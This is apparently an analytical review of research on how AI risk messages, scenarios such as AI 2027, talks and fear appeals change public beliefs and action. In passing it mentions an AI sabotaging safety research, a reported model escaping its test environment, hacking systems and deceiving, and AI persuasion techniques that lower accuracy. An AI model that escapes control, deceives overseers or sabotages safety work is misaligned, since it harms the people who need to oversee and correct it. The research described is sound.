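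Testing a policy against a single story can also lead people to reject good policies. The team gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. It argues that such a law would do little in the *AI 2027* scenario once a company had to choose between using a possibly dangerous AI and losing its lead to China. But the team accepts that liability could help if the main danger were people misusing AI, or as part of a larger set of policies.

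This error could be large, as the invented example shows. If a policy blocked the military and economic routes but did nothing about the six-step story, and the first route's probability stayed the same, the chance of losing control would fall from 51% to 26%. Yet anyone who tested the policy only against the six-step story would conclude that it was useless.

### Matching detail to the question

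One coherent story is enough to suggest that an event is possible, as long as each step could happen. The probability of the general outcome also depends on the other routes to it, so the probability of one story is only a minimum. Someone who gives the six-step story a 26% chance has to give losing control by any route at least 26%. Asking readers for both figures would help researchers distinguish belief in the plot from belief in the broader danger.

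The wording of such questions affects how people answer them. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in it is also in the first. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11%. Asking "In how many of 100 possible futures does this happen?" might help readers of AI scenarios in the same way, although possible futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

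La Fontaine suggests recording people's estimates before they work on scenarios and then asking how a specific event would change them. His example is a marketer in 2014 who sees a 50% chance that wearable computers will soon rival smartphones. She thinks Google's smart glasses have a 13% chance of flopping if she is right about the market and a 35% chance if she is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a flop should lower her estimate to 27%:

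(0.5 × 0.13) / (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.27

A reader of an AI scenario could do the same with an event such as a company discovering that its AI had sabotaged safety research. They would decide in advance how much the discovery should change their estimate, and not change it until the discovery happened.

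## How far do AI risk messages change beliefs, and whose?

Researchers measure how far AI risk messages change beliefs by questioning people before and after they read or hear one, or by comparing them with people who read something else. They have tested headlines, short arguments, longer passages and a public talk. Most of the changes were small. The talk seems to have changed people's beliefs more than the written arguments did, and the people whose beliefs changed most had heard least about the subject before.

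### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings often object that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

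The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one reader in four moved up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale for the same question, and there the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller. After correcting for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, Hoes and Gilardi could no longer distinguish the ten-point result from chance.

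Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five. The critics' best evidence is the second experiment, where the same kind of headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline result after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. These results are good evidence against a big distraction effect on individual readers. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, whereas a survey participant can give every risk a high score.

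The rise on the capability question doesn't necessarily mean that readers came to expect a catastrophe. The question asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone who thought AI could destroy humanity but was sure it wouldn't could still answer that it was likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added a separate question about the next ten years, but their article reports the headlines' effect on belief in a catastrophe only for capability.

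Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Yet they rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, much as the German public rated surveillance worse than extinction. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents the experiments as a sign that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible ones and take both seriously. The likelihood ratings fit that description, but the seriousness ratings look more like quick answers, because few people who stopped to think would rate biased software as serious as the end of humanity.

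### Arguments, counterarguments and music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls from 2024 that used short written arguments, which give readers more to reason about than headlines do. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant estimated existential risk, defined here as the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave the estimate again.

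In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Estimates averaged 24% and rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance in about one poll in 17. The arguments may have persuaded a few people on balance, but the poll is only weak evidence of that.

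In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Chance would rarely produce a 21-to-7 split, but different people took part in each round, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

The reversal could be a sign of careful thought, since readers who weigh both sides and find the objections stronger should lower their estimates. It could also mean that people go along with whatever they read last. A commenter on the polls proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, the second interpretation would look more likely, at least if the replies were no better than the objections.

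One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument.

That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the decoy also ranked third from last at raising estimates of extinction risk. People could find it a good argument about music and still see that it had nothing to do with extinction. Rating an argument as "compelling" evidently doesn't mean being persuaded by it. One participant gave an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

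The least effective argument was an appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Half the participants had estimates of 11% or more, so, as another commenter noticed, the 5% figure was lower than many participants' own estimates. It could worry a reader who starts at 1% but reassure one who starts at 20%. Arguments about people losing control of ordinary processes, or gaining access to catastrophic tools, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with bad goals.

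The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem acceptable. Since the format made such a difference, many participants probably had no settled estimate for an argument to change. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking, so its details are better treated as ideas to test in a proper experiment than as findings.

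### Experts and an emotive passage

People who work on AI are more likely to have settled views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. Field assigned each person one of four texts at random:

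- a passage from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of how AI might develop over the next few years, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario
- an extract in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, explains the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
- part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies
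- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention extinction or human-level AI and served as the neutral comparison.

Concern rose slightly after participants read the texts, but Field couldn't establish that any of the texts caused this. The emotive passage and the neutral article had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and may be defensive when a text challenges their view.

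Field's study is too small to support much of this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size will reliably detect a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations and usually miss one that is half as large. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, if their participants' answers varied about as much as those of Field's experts, so Field could have missed an effect of that size. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small. The result is still evidence against the idea that one vivid passage will greatly change what experts believe.

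Some participants scrutinised what they read. Asked for the most implausible part, one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line without asking whether it would level off, and pointed out that the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors of physically impossible size. Russell's extract was rated the most plausible but, as with the music argument, a good rating doesn't mean that the text changed anyone's estimate.

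Expertise in AI is also different from familiarity with arguments about AI risk. Only 21% of Field's participants knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. People who knew more about such ideas were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. It is at least as plausible that concern leads to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject.

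### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares directly asked people how familiar they were with the arguments. Their Harvard event consisted of a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation and 13 minutes of audience questions. The average estimate of existential risk rose by about six percentage points, but 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys didn't change their estimate. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. People with little or moderate familiarity accounted for most of the increase.

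| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. Estimates before the event didn't differ much between the groups, so newcomers weren't catching up from a low starting point. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.80 points on a five-point scale compared with an average of 0.30.

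The result for experts is the least certain part of this pattern, because it comes from ten self-described experts, of whom two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Even if experts were just as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal", about one in 12 groups of ten would include nobody who did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more useful, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. That could explain why two people lowered their estimates, but there are many other possible explanations.

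The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, which is a less obvious weakness. Someone who has just heard an hour of surprising arguments may decide they knew only "a little" before. If being persuaded leads people to call themselves newcomers, the table would look the same even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The answer options add some noise because attendees chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A change from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a rise of 20 points, and a change from 41% to 59% counted as no change.

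The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it started, 57% of the 89 people who answered both surveys put the risk at 40% or more. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%, though the Harvard respondents were also told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Another forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results from the 89 overstate how persuasive the event was.

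Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book, and co-wrote the study with Kestin. His involvement makes the lack of a comparison group more serious, though it doesn't make the figures wrong, and he and Kestin list many of the limitations themselves. The organisers could have asked half the audience to give their second estimate after a talk on another subject. Splitting people up is easy. The blog experiment in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* assigned readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth dates.

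The Harvard event and the AI Impacts polls both included counterarguments, but estimates moved in opposite directions. This may be because the polls listed objections without any reply, while the event had an experienced advocate on stage to answer them. This is a guess, since the audiences and arguments also differed. Letting a critic speak last would be an easy way to test it.

### "More concerned than before"

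Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people whether a message changed them. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI systems could pursue goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said they supported regulation more.

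The 79% can't be read as the share of people whose beliefs changed, because Wilson didn't ask how concerned people were beforehand and had no comparison group that read something irrelevant. Asking people how a text affected their concern suggests to them that it should have had an effect, and a friend of the author may feel that especially strongly. AI Impacts asked people for a number twice and found that 65% didn't change it. Some of the difference between the two results could be real, because a person can become more concerned about a risk without thinking it more likely.

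Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect on concern, with Cohen's *f* of 0.228. Here, *f* measures how much concern differed among readers of the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed it. Those differences were too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.18). The story about losing control scored highest, which is worth testing in a larger sample. The study doesn't show whether a frightening story affects concern differently from an argument that makes people think.

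### Why might newcomers move more?

The Harvard table and a science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues both suggest that familiarity matters. In the experiment, personal stories had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject, as the researchers had predicted. This pattern has several possible explanations, with very different implications for how newcomers were thinking.

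Newcomers may simply learn more. An attendee who has read three books on AI risk already knows most of what Soares can say in 13 minutes, but a newcomer doesn't. It would then be reasonable for the newcomer to change their estimate in response to the evidence and for the expert not to.

Some focus groups from the summer of 2026 fit this account. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which people reacted to messages about AI risk moment by moment. The first round used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second, the consultancy replaced the warnings with a real event in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk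 of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

An actual incident is better evidence than a famous person's opinion, so these participants may have been reasoning well. But they were also horrified, and the story reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, partly because the new script mentioned science fiction. Engagious changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect, so it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the information and how much from fear.

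The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI systems were most persuasive in long conversations packed with information, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Newcomers are the least able to notice the inaccuracies, so they could be reasoning carefully from false claims.

Another possibility is that everyone hears the same evidence but newcomers hold their existing views more loosely. A simple way to write this is

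new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × the estimate the message supports

where *w* is the weight a person gives the message, between 0 and 1. Suppose a newcomer and an expert both start at 50% and hear a talk that supports 90%. If the newcomer gives it a weight of 0.2, their estimate rises to 58%. If the expert gives it 0.025, theirs rises to 51%. Neither is being irrational, since a person who has already considered a hundred arguments should give less weight to one more.

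This account also helps explain how Field's experts responded. Many of them didn't know the main ideas in AI safety, so if novelty alone decided how much people's beliefs changed, those ideas should have had more effect on them. But they had years of experience with AI systems and may have had firm views about what such systems can do, which a short extract wouldn't outweigh.

We can't tell how much someone has deliberated from how loosely they hold a view. The newcomer at 58% may have worked through the talk step by step, or just moved some way towards the speaker. Kestin and Soares recorded people's confidence before the event, so they could help to test the account by checking whether those who were least sure moved furthest, however familiar they were with the subject.

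A more worrying explanation is that newcomers can't think of objections. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, they may be motivated to examine an argument but lack the knowledge to do so. The AI Impacts polls offer some support, because estimates fell when readers were shown counterarguments and rose when they had to supply their own. If this explanation is right, a good objection could easily reverse newcomers' new estimates later, even if they had listened carefully and felt sure of their conclusion.

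Researchers could test whether newcomers are learning from evidence or simply can't object by giving them either a strong argument or a deliberately weak one. Both would work on people who can't object, but the strong argument should work much better if people are learning from evidence. The music decoy is the closest to such a test so far, and it raised estimates less than most of the real arguments did. This suggests ordinary readers can reject an irrelevant argument, though a subtle flaw in a relevant one is much harder to spot.

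Social pressure could also produce the pattern without changing anyone's beliefs. Someone who arrives unsure and spends an hour in a room full of worried people may pick a higher number because it seems to be the expected answer. Experts face a different pressure, to protect their reputation and stay consistent with their public position. A listener who defers to a knowledgeable speaker, rather than just trying to please them, does come to believe the claim. Deferring can be sensible, but it requires little thought about the argument. A survey a month later, sent by an organisation with no link to the speaker, would show whether the higher numbers had lasted outside the room.

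These explanations can all be true of one audience, or even of one person. A campaigner may be happy that 60% of newcomers in the Harvard table raised their estimates, but a teacher would want to know how many of them could now explain the best objection.

### Opinion outside the experiments

Few Americans in late 2026 were hearing about AI risk for the first time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that Wilson cites, 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks. The questions differ too much for the gap between these figures to measure the change, but concern has probably risen by much more than any single message has raised it in an experiment.

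Most of the rise may have come from one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, those figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of new models, warnings and incidents, so information alone would not explain the difference unless conservatives follow different news. People may also be taking their views from politicians and commentators they trust. Conservatives in the Engagious groups discounted what AI executives said but responded to an incident, which is consistent with this.

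Familiarity with AI products seems to have a different effect from familiarity with the arguments. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Users may have been more concerned because they had seen what the tools could do, or because they were younger and had read more about AI. An experimenter who asks only "How familiar are you with AI?" would group a daily chatbot user with a reader of safety research, although a takeover story might affect them very differently.

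People can also be concerned about existential risk without thinking it likely, and polls about likelihood tend to produce lower figures than polls about concern. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in early summer that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Answers like these are hard to take as settled beliefs, for the same reason that the AI Impacts participants' numbers are.

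People who worry about AI differ over which danger concerns them more. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. The AI Impacts participants had likewise responded more to arguments about human failings than to those about hostile machines. Most takeover scenarios therefore describe a danger that the public finds less believable than harm caused by humans. The difference is one of degree, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans also worry about AI harming people by acting on its own.

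The headline experiments and the AI Impacts polls both date from 2024, before most of this rise in concern. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, describes an October survey of 5,273 adults in which more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Repeating the 2024 experiments now could produce smaller effects, because fewer participants would be new to the subject, or larger ones, because real incidents have made the warnings more believable. People who follow AI news closely should show the smallest effect if familiarity limits it, but they might change their beliefs the most if credibility matters more.

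## Does fear of AI lead people to act or to turn away?

Most Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, but few voters treat it as a top issue. Some may think they can do nothing about it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such worries since the 1950s, mostly by testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to change attitudes or behaviour.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

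The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, explains why a frightening message might fail. People first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious and personal, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

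A smoker who fears lung cancer, believes that quitting would protect her and thinks she can do it will concentrate on the danger and try to quit. A smoker who has failed to quit five times may see no way to reduce the danger, so she might try to reduce her fear instead by changing the subject, deciding that doctors exaggerate or resenting the people who make anti-smoking adverts. According to the model, scaring her more will only make her try harder to avoid the message.

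An *AI 2027* author suspected that some readers dismissed the scenario because dismissing it was comforting. The model allows for that, but also for readers who see little threat and lose interest. Both kinds of reader might close the page and call the story science fiction, so an observer couldn't tell them apart without knowing whether they had been afraid.

### Fear appeals usually work a little

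*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, that compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person who received a frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

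| What the message did | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Assured people that the response works or that they can carry it out | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Recommended a one-off action, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Stressed how severe the threat is and the reader's own risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed only how severe the threat is | 0.23 |

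Messages without an assurance still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Less encouragingly for writers of extinction scenarios, messages that stressed only the severity of a threat changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour.

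*Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, gives Witte's model more support. Only six experiments met its criteria, which were to vary both threat and efficacy and to measure what people did. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations.

Six experiments aren't many, but they test the model more directly than Tannenbaum and colleagues did by comparing messages with and without an assurance. Leaving out the assurance doesn't make people feel helpless. For example, people know that smokers can quit, even if a poster doesn't mention it. So the finding that fear appeals rarely backfire may not apply to a threat that people think they can't influence.

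There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI. Most of the experiments concerned health, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. Experiments that show people a message also can't identify those who would normally have avoided it.

### What an extinction scenario offers its readers

*AI 2027* offered bets and prizes, which suit forecasters better than frightened readers with no forecasting experience. In its scenario, a committee decides whether to slow down AI development, and readers have no part in the decision. The 2023 statement on extinction called for making the risk a global priority but didn't name anything a member of the public could do.

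Readers who look for a way to respond themselves will find few options that seem both feasible and effective. Almost anyone can sign a petition, but one signature seems unlikely to stop a company or a rival state. Research on controlling AI might do more, but few people have the training for it. Individuals also can't opt out of a world with dangerous AI, whereas quitting smoking protects the person who quits even if nobody else does.

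Whether people act may therefore depend more on what they believe they can do together than on what they believe they can do alone. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) summarises research in which people act when they share a grievance, identify with a group and believe that coordinated effort can change something. *AI 2027* includes protesters, but company and government officials make the important decisions.

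Hopeful messages have mixed effects, according to the same summary. Showing people attainable solutions can increase hope and support for policy. But news of progress can weaken motivation if it makes the problem seem solved, or if it leaves out who is responsible for the remaining work. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* could have either effect. Readers may be relieved that humans keep control without learning how to help bring that about.

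Direct comparisons of hopeful and fearful messages about AI are hard to find, and climate researchers have had trouble producing the emotions they wanted to study. In an experiment with 1,654 people reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, the letters had no clear effect on fear, hope, guilt or motivation. Letters from a future child left readers slightly less relaxed about the future, but that result was barely statistically significant.

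### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Some campaigners think they should talk to the public about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

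The jobs theme performed best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose helps separate messages that they might all have rated four out of five. But it only produces a ranking, so one theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had been gripping. A single message could also lower its theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst.

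Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only stated preferences, not whether people acted. They also didn't measure fear. In the AI Impacts polls, people rated an irrelevant argument about music as one of the most compelling, which is a reason to doubt that stated preferences predict action.

Even job loss, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In a survey that some of the same researchers ran in five countries in June 2025, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% of students feared they would struggle to find work. But people in focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, which seemed within their power but was not the response campaigners wanted.

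The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they have an interest in how people campaign on AI. Their paper argues for mobilising the public over jobs and children, then using that support to win safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they may not have wanted this result, but they present the test as validation of a strategy they favour.

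One suggestion is that extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Its proponents acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by valuing themselves and belonging to a culture that will outlive them. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture and their existing beliefs more strongly. In a typical experiment, participants write about either their own death or something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, they read an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about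 death will judge the essay's author more harshly.

Several hundred studies reported effects of this kind, but recent attempts to repeat them have often failed. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and couldn't reproduce the result, with or without the original authors' involvement. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, one with 784 Americans.

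Selective publication may explain some of the earlier positive results. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but methods that correct for publication bias gave estimates between −0.36 and 0.15.

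One failed replication used a topic fairly close to an AI takeover. In *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023), 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, while others wrote about their own death, losing everyone close to them, or dental pain. Defensiveness was measured by how harshly people rated an essay's author. Writing about the end of the world made people no more defensive than writing about dental pain. Writing about their own death didn't make them more defensive either. That group gave the essay's author an average rating of 3.55 out of seven, compared with 3.56 among everyone else. One follow-up analysis found harsher ratings after the end-of-the-world task than after the own-death task, but the researchers ran many such analyses. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

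Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested more than 3,400 people in 11 countries. Those who had written about dying produced more death-related words in word puzzles, for example by completing "coff" as "coffin". The effect was strongest straight after the writing task. This finding does not show that thinking about death makes people reject warnings about AI.

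Fear appeals that mention death also seem to work. In the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, these appeals had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. Appeals that didn't mention death had a same-day effect of 0.34, so mentioning it may slightly reduce the same-day effect, although the confidence intervals overlap.

The message test gives the theory little support. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. Messages about children were among the strongest, even though focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If death isn't what puts people off, removing the word "extinction" from a message won't help much. Witte's model suggests instead giving people a believable way to respond to the threat.

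### Fast growth and distant lives

People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, the tasks would be 1,024 times as long, but someone who extended the first six months of growth in a straight line would expect them to be only 11 times as long.

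Difficulty grasping exponential growth could make *AI 2027* feel absurd to some readers, as Trippenbach and colleagues propose. But it explains little about their own test, because a one-line warning about extinction needn't involve growth. Some critics of the scenario, such as Steve Newman, also understand exponential growth but expect bottlenecks.

Lack of personal relevance is a more plausible explanation, because Ashkinaze and colleagues made distant risks feel closer with stories about participants' own lives. However, support for policy clearly rose in only one of their two experiments. The message test can't isolate personal relevance either, because losing a job is also more familiar than extinction and seems more likely to most people. A better test would compare two messages about extinction, only one of which mentioned the reader's family.

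In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues address an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*. They believe it changed opinion and policy even though its subject, nuclear war, was also an existential threat. They argue that this threat wasn't remote, because millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But surveys from the time suggest that the film changed opinion much less than they assume.

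### *The Day After*

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and what happens to ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win people over, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would cause public hysteria. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave many viewers feeling hopeless because it didn't address how to prevent a war.

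The campaigners tried to fill that gap by organising viewing parties and rallies, distributing discussion guides and publicising phone numbers for people who wanted to help prevent nuclear war. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, one of the places destroyed in the film. Doctors in the antinuclear movement kept the next day free for distraught viewers, but the hotlines stayed mostly quiet. One operator said people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one".

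Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film didn't transform opinions on weapons or nuclear war, and it didn't mobilise a new movement. To the researchers' surprise, it helped President Reagan, whose arms policies the nuclear freeze campaigners opposed.

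Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found bigger changes because they asked about more than government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. They were also more likely than before to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Witte's model predicts that people this frightened and helpless will turn away instead.

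People say they will act much more readily than they do it, and Crossen and colleagues found no corresponding wave of activism. Together, the two results suggest that a frightening film can make people want to act while lowering their confidence that acting will help. The film itself may not have caused all the changes, though. Many also appeared in people who hadn't watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, adds that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out.

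Reagan may have benefited because his government offered frightened viewers the simple response of trusting it. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that American policy had been preventing nuclear war for decades. The freeze campaigners had the harder task of convincing people that protest would work. If this explanation is right, an AI company could gain support from a frightening scenario by presenting itself as the one that can keep AI under control.

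Reagan watched the film about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck, however, finds no immediate change in foreign policy. Reagan pressed on with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, which he saw as the best hope of preventing a war. Unlike almost everyone else who saw the film, he had the power to act on his fear, but that fear could have led him to build either more weapons or fewer.

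### When fear helps people think

Most of these studies measured what people believed, intended or did, and fear can change all three without making people think harder. For example, a frightened reader might sign a linked petition within a minute, which is what the campaigner wanted. The features that made fear appeals most effective, such as asking for a one-off action and assuring people that it works, also leave people little to figure out for themselves.

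Witte's model and De Neys's account of deliberation suggest that fear should prompt the most thought in people who believe something could help but aren't yet sure what. Fear gives people a reason to pay attention, but if they see no possible response, further thought only prolongs the fear, so they have a reason to stop. If one response seems obviously right, they have little left to decide.

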